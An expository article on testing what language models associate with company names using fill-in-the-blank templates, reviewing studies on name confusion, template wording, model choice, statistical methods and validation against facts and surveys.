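Many companies are named after people, so a model can confuse a company with a person or another company that shares its name. In Sedova and colleagues' test, one model gave the birth date of "Tesla" as 10 July 1856, which is the inventor's. BERT might also fill blanks about a plumbing firm called Lehman & Sons with words about failure, because the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Masking the attribute doesn't solve this, since the name that prompts the association is still in the sentence. A tester could use the shared part of the name in the name of a different kind of firm and see whether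 the association still appears.

### Rare and new names

If a company is obscure, a score near zero is hard to interpret. The model's training data may have contained equal amounts of praise and criticism of the company, or no mention of it. In *AmchiBias*, the two models with the lowest rate of splitting showed stereotypes that were 16 and 20 percentage points weaker for communities little known outside Goa than for groups known across India. Barbosa and colleagues attribute this to the models' lack of knowledge of Goan culture rather than a lack of prejudice.

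A famous name doesn't guarantee a reliable result either. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested how well models find names in a text to answer questions. The models did best on names that appear roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in the training data, and worse on rarer and more frequent ones. The paper examines whether models do worse on frequent names in Arabic partly because those names have other meanings.

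Companies founded after a model's training are an extreme case. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Entity Cloze By Date*, collected about 2,100 entities that first appeared between 2017 and 2021, around a tenth of them businesses. They hid a few words after the name in sentences from Wikipedia and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Lower is better. These are the results for T5, a model that generates the missing words and had finished training before 2020:

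| Sentence | Popular entities | New in 2017–2019 | New in 2020–2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name replaced by "the entity" | 18.3 | 22.4 | 26.7 |
| Original name | 13.0 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Original name plus a one-sentence definition | 11.0 | 11.7 | 13.6 |

Using the name instead of "the entity" lowered T5's perplexity by 29% for popular entities and by 27% for entities that could not have been in its training data. Some of this may be because "the entity" is an odd phrase in an encyclopaedia. But new names often contain familiar words, as in "Electrify America", and a model can infer a lot from them. Completions for a new company may therefore reflect little more than the words in its name.

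The definition helped most with the newest entities. In a reputation test, however, a definition that called a company a "pioneer" would change the completions. A tester who adds definitions should use the same neutral wording for every company.

Facebook changed its name to Meta in 2021, three years after the original BERT finished training, so the model can't have learned that both names refer to the same company. Any difference between its completions of "Facebook is a [MASK] company" and "Meta is a [MASK] company" therefore comes from the names rather than the company.

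## How much results change with the wording and the model

After choosing suitable names, a tester still has to write a sentence around them and pick a model to fill the blank. Published tests of gender bias show that changing either one can reverse the result.

### Four ways to say that someone is kind

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, started with the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", used by Kurita and colleagues. They wrote four variants by hand and had a small group of experts in language technology review them. They tested every version on the smaller RoBERTa model with lists of positive and negative character traits. To measure bias, they used the log-probability bias score, which corrects for the base rates of the male and female words. The table shows the percentage of traits that lean male.

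| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE] (original) | 21.74 | 21.10 |
| [TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE] | 66.52 | 70.96 |
| [TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE] | 6.09 | 2.74 |
| Average of all four variants | 52.50 | 55.27 |

With the original template, RoBERTa seems to associate most good traits with women. In the past tense it seems to associate most of them with men, and with "can be described as" nearly all of them go back to women. (The other two variants used "tends to be" and "is prone to being".)

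Seshadri and colleagues describe the change from 21.10% to 55.27% as a 162% increase in the bias measurement. This is confusing, because 50% is the balanced value and 55.27% is much closer to it than 21.10% is. But the average doesn't show that the model is balanced. The standard deviation across the four variants is about 37 percentage points, so the average describes none of them very well.

The variants also aren't exact paraphrases, so some of the variation may come from real differences in meaning. "He was generous" can suggest that the man is dead, and "prone to being" usually introduces a fault. Still, a tester checking whether a model associates men with generosity could reasonably have picked any of the three templates in the table, and would have no way to tell which answer was right.

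In a related test, they reworded sentences for a sentiment classifier built on the same model and checked whether it rated sentences about men or women more positively. The result changed category for 13 of 40 rewordings. A significant lean towards men disappeared in nine of the 13 and reversed in only one.

### Why all the traits move together

Rewording the template changes how many traits lean male, both positive and negative, but the gap between the two kinds never exceeds five percentage points in any row of the table. With all three templates, a tester would find little sign that RoBERTa associates men with better traits than women.

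The base-rate correction may explain this. With "he" and "she" as targets, the score can be rearranged as

score(trait) = log[P(he | trait) / P(she | trait)] − log[P(he | trait masked) / P(she | trait masked)]

The second term comes from the sentence with both slots masked, so it is the same for every trait in a template. If a new wording changes this term, all the scores shift by the same amount. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first term is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across the traits. If the second term is 1.3, 20% of the traits lean male. If it is 0.8, 70% do, although the first term hasn't changed for any trait. The paper reports only the percentages, so we can't check whether this happened.

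If rewording a prompt shifts the results for every name equally, the problem is less serious for comparisons between companies, because the shift cancels in a double contrast. But rewording could also affect some companies more than others, and that difference wouldn't cancel.

### The same template in another model

Kurita and colleagues used the original template and the same score, and found that 80.0% of positive traits lean male in BERT. Seshadri and colleagues found 21.74% in RoBERTa. The change of model is an obvious explanation for the 58-point gap, but the two studies could also differ in their word lists or in details of the code.

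*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it uses the same templates and word lists for seven models. It scores nine groups of positive traits, such as empathy and openness. A positive score means that the model associates the traits more with men than with women.

| Model | Lowest of nine scores | Highest of nine scores |
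| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, smaller | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| BERT, larger | +0.35 | +1.01 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | −0.43 | +0.54 |
| RoBERTa, larger | −1.08 | −0.26 |

The larger BERT leans male in all nine groups, while the larger RoBERTa leans female in all nine. Changing the model can therefore reverse the result even when the wording stays the same. Differences in training text can't fully explain this, because the smaller BERT was trained on the same text as the larger one but leans female, though so slightly that Shrestha and colleagues count it as almost completely unbiased.

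Here too, the scores for good and bad traits move together. Adding the opposites of the traits for the larger RoBERTa, with the sign of their scores reversed, moved the score for serenity from −1.00 to −0.08. The paper suggests that this is because sentences with negative traits are more common. A simpler explanation is that the model links both "calm" and its opposite more strongly with women, so the two scores nearly cancel.

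Even two copies of the same model can differ if their training starts from different random numbers. Seshadri and colleagues mention MultiBERTs, 25 versions of the smaller BERT that researchers released for checking this. Running a company template through all 25 would show how much a score depends on the training run.

### Templates that are meant to be neutral

One way to reduce the influence of wording is to use sentences with almost no content, such as "This is the _". In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) checked whether such templates give consistent results. They drew 20 random sets of ten professions and measured the gender bias of each set with each template, using an embedding association test, which compares vectors instead of probabilities. Templates that measure the same bias should rank the sets in roughly the same order.

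The correlations between templates were very weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the _" and "The _ is there", which contain the same words, gave results with a slight negative correlation. The problem may be smaller than these correlations suggest, because the sets came from the same lists of professions and may not have differed much in bias. If so, even good templates would rank them differently.

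The method of extracting a vector also affected the results. BERT adds a marker called [CLS] at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use its vector to represent the whole sentence. Scores based on this vector correlated only weakly with scores from other methods. The vector of the inserted word gave more consistent results across templates. A fill-in-the-blank test doesn't require this choice because it uses the probabilities from the output layer.

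It doesn't avoid the effect of the template, however. Delobelle and colleagues also compared the probabilities that different templates produce for the blank. They used relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. These are some of the distances from "This is the _":

| Template | All words | Gendered words only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That is the _ | 0.70 | 0.05 |
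| The _ is there. | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| The _ is a person. | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| The _ is a [MASK]. | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| The _ is an engineer. | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| The _ is a nurse with superior technical skills. | 5.02 | 0.72 |

Most of the contentless templates produce a similar balance between male and female words. The template with a second blank mentions no profession, yet its balance differs more from that of "This is the _" than the balance for the sentence about a nurse does. Kurita and colleagues take their base rates from sentences with a second blank. If the second blank changes the balance this much, correcting for these base rates could itself be a large source of variation.

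### Sentences that people actually wrote

Researchers can also hide words in existing text instead of using templates. Shaier and colleagues compared the two approaches on factual questions, testing each fact with both a template and a Wikipedia sentence that states it. Averaged over 16 models, the first choice was correct for 21% of the Wikipedia sentences and 11% of the templates in a large set of Wikidata facts. In a smaller set of facts about people, the figures were 9.4% and 2.5%. The larger BERT ranked first in every case, but the order of the models below it changed. On the Wikidata facts, for example, the larger RoBERTa ranked seventh with Wikipedia sentences and twelfth with templates.

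Real sentences contain extra clues, so higher accuracy on them doesn't prove that they are a better test of what a model knows about a name. One such sentence is "Tan Jiexi (born December 2, [MASK] in Shenzhen, China)", and a model could guess a plausible year without knowing who Tan Jiexi is.

More important for companies, the models repeated the same answers more often with templates, whatever name was in the sentence. This resembles the guided guessing that Cao and colleagues found, in which the answer depends largely on the template.

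Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, studied the gender associations of professions in GPT-2. They compared 17 templates, such as "The metalsmith said that", with shortened Wikipedia definitions of professions. For each prompt, they measured the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. As a control, they replaced the profession with "person".

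| Version of GPT-2 | Templates, profession | Templates, "person" | Wikipedia, profession | Wikipedia, "person" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.038 | 0.050 |

In the small and large versions, about three-quarters of the gap in the templates remained when the profession was removed from the sentence. Alnegheimish and colleagues conclude that templates mostly show the model's default pronoun, and they recommend natural sentences instead. But in their results, most of the gap in natural sentences also remains without the profession, and in the large model it grows, so natural sentences need a control as much as templates do.

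They also report the gap for each template, which ranges from 0.006 for "The … wanted that" to 0.266 for "The … drove because", 44 times as large. Much of this range comes from subtracting probabilities. Neither pronoun is very likely after "wanted that", so the difference has to be small. "He" was twice as probable as "she" in the first template, four times as probable in the second, and more probable in all 17. Log ratios will therefore vary less between templates, and the variation will be easier to interpret.

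### The same problem in newer models

Researchers who test chat models for bias still find that wording matters, but it often affects the size of a bias more than its direction. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a set of questions about stereotypes in Bangladesh, the English bias score of GPT-4.1-mini ranges from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings, and every score for every model is positive. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which looks for bias in models' internal vectors, finds effects about twice as large with templates as with more natural paraphrases.

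In *BiAxisBias* (2026), chat models given three different wordings changed their answer to 10.5% of statements on average. Given the same wording three times, they still changed their answer to 6.3%, so well over half of the apparent effect of wording could be random variation. Masked models return the same probabilities every time for the same input, so any change after a rewording comes from the rewording.

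### Treating templates as a sample

If results vary between templates, researchers can measure the variation and take it into account. Shrestha and colleagues do this with a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that separates the effect they are interested in from variation between the particular templates and words they happened to choose:

score = a + b · gender + u_template + v_word + error

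The score is the association between a gendered word and a trait in one sentence, corrected for the base rate. The bias score, b, is the average difference in score between male and female words. u_template is how far a template's scores lie above or below the average, and v_word is the same for a trait word. Both are "random effects", meaning the regression treats the templates and words as samples from a larger population that the researchers could have used.

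They also give more weight to sentences that the model finds natural. The weight is 1 divided by the sentence's pseudo-perplexity, which converts the pseudo-log-likelihood of its T tokens into a perplexity:

pseudo-perplexity = exp(−pseudo-log-likelihood / T)

The larger BERT gives "She is a considerate person" a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" one of 13.8. The first sentence therefore gets almost eight times as much weight.

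Finally, they calculate R², the share of the variation in scores that gender accounts for. They call a result unbiased if R² is below 0.01, even if the difference is statistically significant. With thousands of sentences, a tiny difference can easily be significant.

They checked the method by repeating two earlier studies of gender in BERT. The first, by Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), covers 60 professions in three groups. The second, by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), covers 104 nouns that apply to either gender, such as "chef" and "customer".

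| Words | Original bias score | Mixed-effects bias score | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professions with a balanced workforce | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Professions dominated by women | −1.18 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| Professions dominated by men | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 104 nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Balanced professions and the 104 nouns have almost the same bias score, but gender accounts for 13% of the variation in scores for the professions and only 6% for the nouns (last column). The same average difference matters less when scores vary a lot for other reasons.

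The two score columns match closely, which shows that the statistics used by Shrestha and colleagues give about the same answer as a plain average. But because they used the original study's model and templates in each case, the match doesn't show whether the answer would hold with different wording.

### What this regression leaves out

The term u_template raises or lowers all the scores in a template, for men and women alike. But what changed in the experiment by Seshadri and colleagues was the difference between men and women, and this regression has only one b for all templates. To allow for the change, it would need a separate gender effect for each template, which statisticians call a random slope:

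score = a + (b + s_template) · gender + u_template + v_word + error

Here s_template is the amount by which the gender gap in one template differs from the average gap. Including this term makes the uncertainty in b depend mainly on the number of templates (six) rather than the number of sentences (thousands).

In the paper's own data, the bias score depends on the wording of the template. Four of the six templates contain the word "personality", as in "she is known for her cautious personality". For the larger BERT, the bias score for empathy is 0.07 with these four and 2.49 with the other two, so the combined score of 0.99 doesn't describe either group well.

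They also split the sentences by pseudo-perplexity for one group of traits in the larger RoBERTa, and found significant bias mainly in sentences scoring below 20. They take this to mean that bias shows up in the most common ways of expressing a trait. But more sentences fall in that range, so a difference of the same size would reach significance more easily there.

Anyone using the weights for companies would need to adjust them first. Pseudo-perplexity includes how well the model predicts the name itself, so a sentence about a famous company would probably count more than the same sentence about an obscure one. A sentence could also get extra weight if the tokeniser splits the company's name. To avoid this, a tester could calculate one weight per template, using a neutral name, and apply it to every company.

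### Agreement between queries and between models

Bao takes a different approach, borrowed from psychology, where researchers check whether the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If k templates have an average correlation of r with each other and their scores vary equally, it is

alpha = k · r / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

Bao measured gender associations for 50 occupations with four templates: "The [MASK] works as a …", "[MASK] works as a …", "[MASK] is a …" and "[MASK] occupation is …". The overall alpha was 0.83, which most researchers would consider good. With four templates, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.55 between templates. Alpha rises with the number of templates, so ten templates would have the same alpha with an average correlation of only 0.33.

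Bao compares 12 models using the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in the numbers comes from differences between the test sentences rather than disagreement between models. One version applies to a single model and another to the average of all 12.

| Test | Single model | Average of 12 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender of 50 occupations | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Gender of 3,644 first names | 0.59 | 0.95 |
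| Liking of flowers and insects | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Black and Asian people as masculine or feminine | 0.19 | 0.74 |

Bao concludes that researchers should use several models because a single one is often unreliable. The poor agreement between Bao's models on occupations supports this. Most studies of companies use one or two models. If models agree as poorly on companies, a different choice of model could well change the results.

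The high figures in the last column are less reassuring, for two reasons. Eight of the 12 models learned from the same books and Wikipedia text, so they may share errors. The statistic also uses the raw log-probabilities of the words in the blank. For flowers and insects, those words include "like" and "dislike", and models would agree quite well if they all gave "like" a higher probability than "dislike", whatever the flower or insect.

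### Why a high alpha doesn't settle the matter

A high alpha seems to contradict Seshadri and colleagues, but both results can be true. Alpha depends on whether templates put the items in the same order, and it ignores any shift that affects all items equally. Suppose two templates give these scores for three traits (invented numbers, positive means male):

| Trait | "is" | "was" |
| --- | --- | --- |
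| Kind | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clever | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brave | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The correlation is perfect and alpha is 1, but all three traits lean female with the first template and male with the second. In the occupation study, Bao also standardises the scores within each template and model, which removes such shifts before averaging.

Bao's four templates are also very similar, since they are all in the present tense and simply state a person's job. They show that the order of the occupations holds under small changes of wording, but not that it would hold in the past tense or with "can be described as". A tester can nearly always get a high alpha by writing several versions of one sentence.

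Bao's results are encouraging up to a point, because comparisons between companies often need only the order. But alpha doesn't support the claim that a model's associations with a company are positive, rather than just more positive than those with its rivals.

### Designing a test for companies

A sound test of what a model associates with a company would use templates that differ by more than a synonym. They could vary in tense, in who is speaking and in whether the sentence is about products, jobs or shares. Some could come from real articles, with every company's name inserted into the same sentences so that no company benefits from a more favorable context. The tester should finalize the list before seeing any results, since otherwise it is too easy to keep only the templates that give the desired result.

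For each template, the tester would calculate a double contrast, for example comparing "great" with "terrible" and the company with the average of a few dozen invented names. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like for one company. X stands for the name.

| Template | Company minus control names |
| --- | --- |
| X is a [MASK] company. | 0.6 |
| X is a [MASK] firm. | 0.5 |
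| X is a [MASK] business. | 0.4 |
| X is a really [MASK] company. | 0.3 |
| People say X is [MASK]. | 0.1 |
| Working with X was [MASK]. | 0.0 |
| My experience with X has been [MASK]. | −0.1 |
| Investors think X is [MASK]. | −0.2 |

With only the first four templates, the average is 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66), which looks like a clear positive association. With all eight, the average is 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.44), so the data are compatible with no association. The first interval is narrow because the first four templates are nearly the same sentence. The intervals are calculated as if the templates were a random sample, so they don't account for a tester choosing only one kind.

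The control names can also show whether the intervals are wide enough. The tester can treat each invented name as if it were the company and compare it with the other invented names. About one in 20 of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. If one in four does, the test produces too many false associations, and its intervals for real companies need to be wider.

Someone who wants to know how English-language writers describe a company should average over several models, preferably with different training texts. Someone studying a product that runs on FinBERT should test FinBERT itself, and can use other models to check whether an association is peculiar to FinBERT or common to most models. In both cases the tester should report each model's result separately, since an average near zero could come from two models that lean in opposite directions, as the larger versions of BERT and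 RoBERTa do on gender.

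## Whether the scores match facts and human opinion

A test can give consistent results across many templates and models and still measure the wrong thing. If the scores depended only on how common a company's name is, the ranking would be consistent but contain no information about reputation. Researchers have to compare the scores with something outside the model to find out what they measure.

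The firmest comparison for the scores is with facts, such as the share of nurses who are men. Surveys record what people say they think, while psychological tests are meant to measure associations that people may not report. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. If someone sorts faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists take this as a sign that the person associates flowers with pleasantness.

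Bommasani and Liang argue in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that existing bias measures haven't earned trust, and they start their own by defining the bias they want to measure. Company tests need the same step because "what the model associates with Nokia" could mean press coverage, public opinion or how software will treat the name, and each needs a different check.

### Jobs and first names

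Bao ran 15 validity studies of fill-in-the-blank scores. The first compared scores for how strongly models associate 50 occupations with men rather than women with the percentage of male workers in each occupation, taken from US labour statistics. Averaged over 12 models and four templates, the scores correlate with these percentages at 0.74, so they account for a bit more than half of their variation.

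Two more studies do the same for first names, using US birth records. The table also includes an older score based on GloVe word vectors, which measures whether a word's vector is closer to male or female words.

| Items | Blank score and facts | Blank score and word vectors | Word vectors and facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 occupations | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 50 names given to both sexes | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
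| 3,644 names | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

For occupations, the word vectors match the facts significantly better than the masked models do. Ordinary text evidently contains a lot of information about who does which job, and the blank score captures only part of it. The blank score compares better with the word vectors on names. Most of the 3,644 names belong almost entirely to one sex, so Bao also analysed the log odds of a name being male. The blank score alone explains 73.5% of the variation in these log odds, the word vectors alone explain 63.5%, and the two together explain 77.6%.

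With a single model and a single template, the correlation for occupations ranges from 0.37 to 0.80. The smaller RoBERTa reaches 0.80 with all four templates, which is better than the average of all 12 models. But only a comparison with the labour statistics shows that RoBERTa was the best choice. Someone testing company reputations has no such data to check against, so averaging is safer.

### Attitudes and stereotypes

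Bao then tried to reproduce four attitudes that the IAT has found in people. To "I [MASK] rose" Bao added a second template, "Most people [MASK] rose", again comparing "like" with "dislike". As a control, Bao repeated each test with "notice" and "ignore", which also differ in tone but don't express liking. These are the effect sizes, averaged over the two templates:

| Comparison | Like or dislike | Notice or ignore | IAT in people |
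| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers over insects | 0.37 | 0.08 (not significant) | 1.35 |
| Musical instruments over weapons | 0.43 | −0.02 (not significant) | 1.66 |
| European American over African American names | 0.50 | −0.60 | 1.17 |
| Young over old people's names | 0.68 | −0.28 | 1.42 |

All four attitudes have the same direction as in people. The sizes are harder to compare, because the IAT figures depend on how much people vary and Bao's on how much words vary. The order of the sizes doesn't match either, with a rank correlation of zero between the first and last columns, although four items are far too few to settle the question. The study supports using the score to tell which of two groups is better liked, but not by how much.

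The control works for flowers and instruments, where "notice" and "ignore" show almost no effect. With names, surprisingly, the models link African American names more strongly with "notice", and this effect is larger than the one for liking. Bao interprets this as a bias in attention, but the study includes no human data to test that. The result may also arise because "I ignore" mostly comes before names that are common in fiction, since most of the 12 models trained on a collection of unpublished novels.

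Four stereotype studies also came out in the expected direction. The models link men with careers more than with family (1.02), with maths more than with the arts (0.44) and with science more than with the arts (0.32), and they link masculinity with Black people more than with Asian people (0.36). Among the three gender stereotypes, the science stereotype is the strongest in the IAT but the weakest in the models.

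Bao asked separately whether men "are interested in" maths and whether they "are good at" it. The effects, 0.48 and 0.39, did not differ significantly. The training text may contain both stereotypes. Alternatively, the models may respond to "men" and "maths" in the same sentence, and the words in between may matter little. If so, a template about a company's products could give much the same result as one about how it treats its staff, and a tester should check this before reporting them as separate findings.

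Psychologists had already found all eight of these effects in people, and the models are unlikely to have matched every direction by luck. But the studies don't show how often the method would indicate an attitude that people don't have. Measuring that would require testing pairs on which people have no preference, such as two lists of equally popular flowers.

### The personalities of women and men

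Shrestha and colleagues compared their mixed-effects scores for seven models with psychological research on personality. In questionnaires, women rate themselves higher than men on agreeableness and lower on emotional stability, while differences in extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are small. In the table, a positive score means that the model links the trait more with men. The last column is the agreeableness score minus the emotional stability score, which would be negative if the model matched the human pattern.

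| Model | Agreeableness | Emotional stability | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, smaller | −0.16 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| BERT, larger | 0.61 | 1.01 | −0.40 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| RoBERTa, larger | −0.77 | −0.26 | −0.51 |
| ALBERT, smaller | −0.16 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| ALBERT, larger | −0.36 | −0.56 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT | −0.05 | −0.21 | 0.16 |

Shrestha and colleagues report that the models' scores partly agree with human questionnaire results. The larger RoBERTa matches them on agreeableness. The larger BERT matches them on emotional stability, though its effect is small and the human effect is medium-sized. But the larger BERT links agreeableness with men, the opposite of the human result.

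Neither match is very impressive, since each of these two models leans the same way on every trait, and a model with a general lean will match human opinion on any trait that happens to go the same way. With that lean removed (last column), both models show the human pattern fairly clearly, the smaller RoBERTa shows it weakly, and the other four don't show it. But in the larger RoBERTa, extraversion leans female even more than agreeableness does (−0.86), while questionnaires find little difference between men and women in extraversion.

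The questionnaires may also be the wrong standard, because they record how people describe themselves, while a model learns from what writers say about others. Comparing the scores with people's beliefs about women and men would make more sense. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) collected such judgments in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* by asking people in the US which traits go with which groups.

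Existing surveys are hard to reuse because many of their terms are not single tokens in the models' vocabularies. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) takes its human data from a series of stereotype studies that began in 1933 and used a list of 84 adjectives. Only 37 of those adjectives are single tokens in all the models it tests. Even more of a reputation survey would be unusable, since its questions often use phrases like "treats its customers fairly".

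### Brands and what consumers think of them

Srivastava and colleagues took their brands and attributes from consumer data that Lovett and colleagues published in 2014, so they could check the models against the same data. They grouped the 40 attributes under five dimensions of brand personality: sincerity, excitement, competence, sophistication and ruggedness. For each product category, such as cars, they ranked the dimensions by the models' scores and compared that ranking with the consumers' ranking. They used both the log-probability bias score and an embedding association test.

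BERT's associations agreed best with consumers' perceptions on both measures, followed by RoBERTa's. DistilBERT did consistently poorly on the log-probability score. These results only rank the models against each other, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the models' associations don't agree with consumers' perceptions. The comparison also covers whole categories, so even a perfect match for cars would not show that a model distinguishes Volvo's reputation from Jeep's.

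The study also checked whether the models reflect the image that a brand wants to have. Marketers sometimes describe this image with 12 archetypes, such as the Hero or the Jester. The study assigned some of the 40 attributes to each archetype, took the five attributes whose vectors were most similar to the brand's, and counted how many belonged to each archetype. For Adidas, Apple, Gap, Pepsi and Porsche, the best-matching archetype shared only one of the five attributes in all five models.

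One in five may be no better than chance. If an archetype had four of the 40 attributes, five attributes drawn at random would include at least one of them 43% of the time. With 12 archetypes to choose from, some archetype would nearly always get a match. The results for Adidas look like this. Its intended archetype is the Creator, and three of the models do put the Creator first, but tied with seven others. The other two models have a five-way tie without the Creator. (This test uses vectors rather than blanks, so it is only indirect evidence about completions.)

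Individual examples look much better. All five models associate Disney most strongly with "magical" and "fun", and IBM scores high on "innovative" and "intelligent". These examples alone would suggest that the models represent brands well, but in the same analysis, "efficient" and Intel are the least similar pair in BART.

### Why companies are harder than jobs

The link between nurses and women appears in a huge number of sentences by different writers, so a model can learn it even if many of those sentences are unusual. A typical company appears in far fewer sentences, so a few articles about one scandal could dominate what the model learns about it. This shortage of text can't fully explain the brand results, because all 697 brands are major ones.

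The standard of comparison is also less clear for companies than for occupations. The share of men among nurses is a single number that changes slowly, but a company's reputation depends on whether the survey covers customers, employees or investors, and it can collapse within a week. Scores from a model whose training text ends in 2018 can differ from a survey from another year without either being wrong.

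Bao's last four studies put a year in the blank, as in "Most women entered the workforce in the year [MASK]". Relative to men, women were more strongly linked with later years of the 20th century than with earlier ones, as historical data would suggest, but the link did not change significantly across the 19th. Bao points out that the models learned from recent text, so the results reflect how people now see the past rather than what people thought at the time. A template that mentions 2005 would likewise give today's view of a company in 2005.

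Writers also disagree about companies, and a model trained on all their writing combines their views. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, avoided this by training separate copies of GPT-2 on tweets by committed Democrats and by committed Republicans. They had each copy write about 16 public figures and 14 social groups, scored the attitudes in the output, and compared the scores with a national survey. The scores matched the survey much better than those from several simpler methods. According to *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026), each model rated the other party's politicians poorly. A single model trained on both sets of tweets might well have given these politicians middling scores that few people in either party would agree with.

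Differences in study design probably explain some of the gap between Bao's results and the brand results. Bao averages across 12 models and compares scores item by item, while the brand study ranks five dimensions within a category, one model at a time. Nobody seems to have run Bao's kind of test on companies and compared the scores with a reputation survey. Research on newer systems also lacks this comparison. *The Language Blind Spot* (2026), which measures how AI answers portray 66 brands in 12 languages, has no human baseline and makes no claim about how people regard the brands.

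Such a test wouldn't be difficult. With 50 companies, a correlation above about 0.28 would be statistically significant. The survey should date from when the model's training text ends. The tester would also need to control for fame, because if both the model and the public rate well-known companies higher, their scores will correlate even if the model has learned nothing about reputation. Running a factual template with the same names, such as "X is a company that makes [MASK]", would also help. If a model doesn't fill in "cars" for a carmaker, there is little reason to trust its score for that company's reputation.

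### What a score can stand for

People who report these scores describe them in at least four ways, and each description needs its own evidence. For a company, the checks might look like this:

| The score describes | Compare it with |
| --- | --- |
| The training text | The tone of the sentences in that text that mention the company |
| The people who wrote the text | A survey of similar writers, such as financial journalists |
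| The public | A reputation survey from the same period |
| The model's later behaviour | The model's output on new texts about the company |

The evidence is strongest that the scores match the training text. In Köksal and colleagues' study of nationalities, the tone of BERT's training sentences correlated at 0.59 with its scores, and Choenni and colleagues changed a model's associations by training it further on news. But two models can learn different associations from similar text. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, gave the same questions about cultural values to two models trained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages. On three of six dimensions, the two models' scores for 13 countries correlated negatively with each other.

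Bao goes further and treats a score as roughly what an average member of the population that wrote the text would answer. To check who these people are, Bao ran "I am [MASK]" through the models and compared four nationalities. American got 48% of the probability, British 25%, Canadian 15% and Australian 12%. The order matches the sizes of the four populations, but their actual shares are 72%, 14%, 8% and 6%. Even if the right people wrote the text, it can differ from their opinions. A Wikipedia editor who dislikes a bank should still write about it neutrally, and a novelist may write "I am British" for a character.

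The evidence on whether the scores match public opinion is mixed. Arora and colleagues turned survey questions into blanks, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is [MASK]", and compared the scores for "important" and "unimportant". They did this with three multilingual models in 13 languages, each standing for one country, and compared the results with two international surveys of values. None of the 51 correlations was significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so a single non-significant result is weak evidence that the scores and survey answers are unrelated. But the correlations average about zero for one survey and 0.07 for the other, which is harder to explain by the small sample. Arora and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a small and unrepresentative group of editors writes Wikipedia in each language.

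Fill-in-the-blank tests predicted survey answers better when the model's training text was closer to what the respondents read. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained BERT further on a week of coronavirus news from a single outlet (CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR). They used it to predict how people who relied on that outlet would answer survey questions, such as whether closing businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". They scored each answer by dividing its probability in the further-trained model by its probability in the original BERT.

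| Method | Correlation with survey answers |
| --- | --- |
| Original BERT | 0.27 |
| BERT trained on the outlet's news | 0.46 |
| The same, counting only the exact answer word | 0.19 |
| The same as the second row, with prompts translated into another language and back | 0.41 |

The main method adds up the probabilities of synonyms, so that "required" counts towards "necessary". Without this, the correlation falls by more than half. A company test that scores only "great" could lose as much, and adding "excellent" and "outstanding" takes no extra effort. However, these correlations are calculated across all questions and audiences together, so an answer that is popular with every audience can raise them even if the models don't distinguish Fox News viewers from New York Times readers.

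Some evidence from models that generate text supports the last reading, that a score predicts what the model will do later. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) measured how strongly Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, associates 399 words with pleasant and unpleasant terms, then asked it to rate the same words from one to five. The association scores correlated at 0.73 with the model's own ratings and at 0.70 with human ratings. But the model's ratings correlated at 0.89 with the human ones, so asking the model directly estimated human opinion better than measuring its associations did.

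Hodel and colleagues chose their templates by how well they matched human data, which included at least two of the datasets later used for testing. They made that choice using GPT-2, so it is less likely to have raised the Mistral scores. The 399 words are also mostly ordinary vocabulary, and people agree far more about "sunrise" and "poison" than about Tesla.

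## How the test compares with other measures of bias

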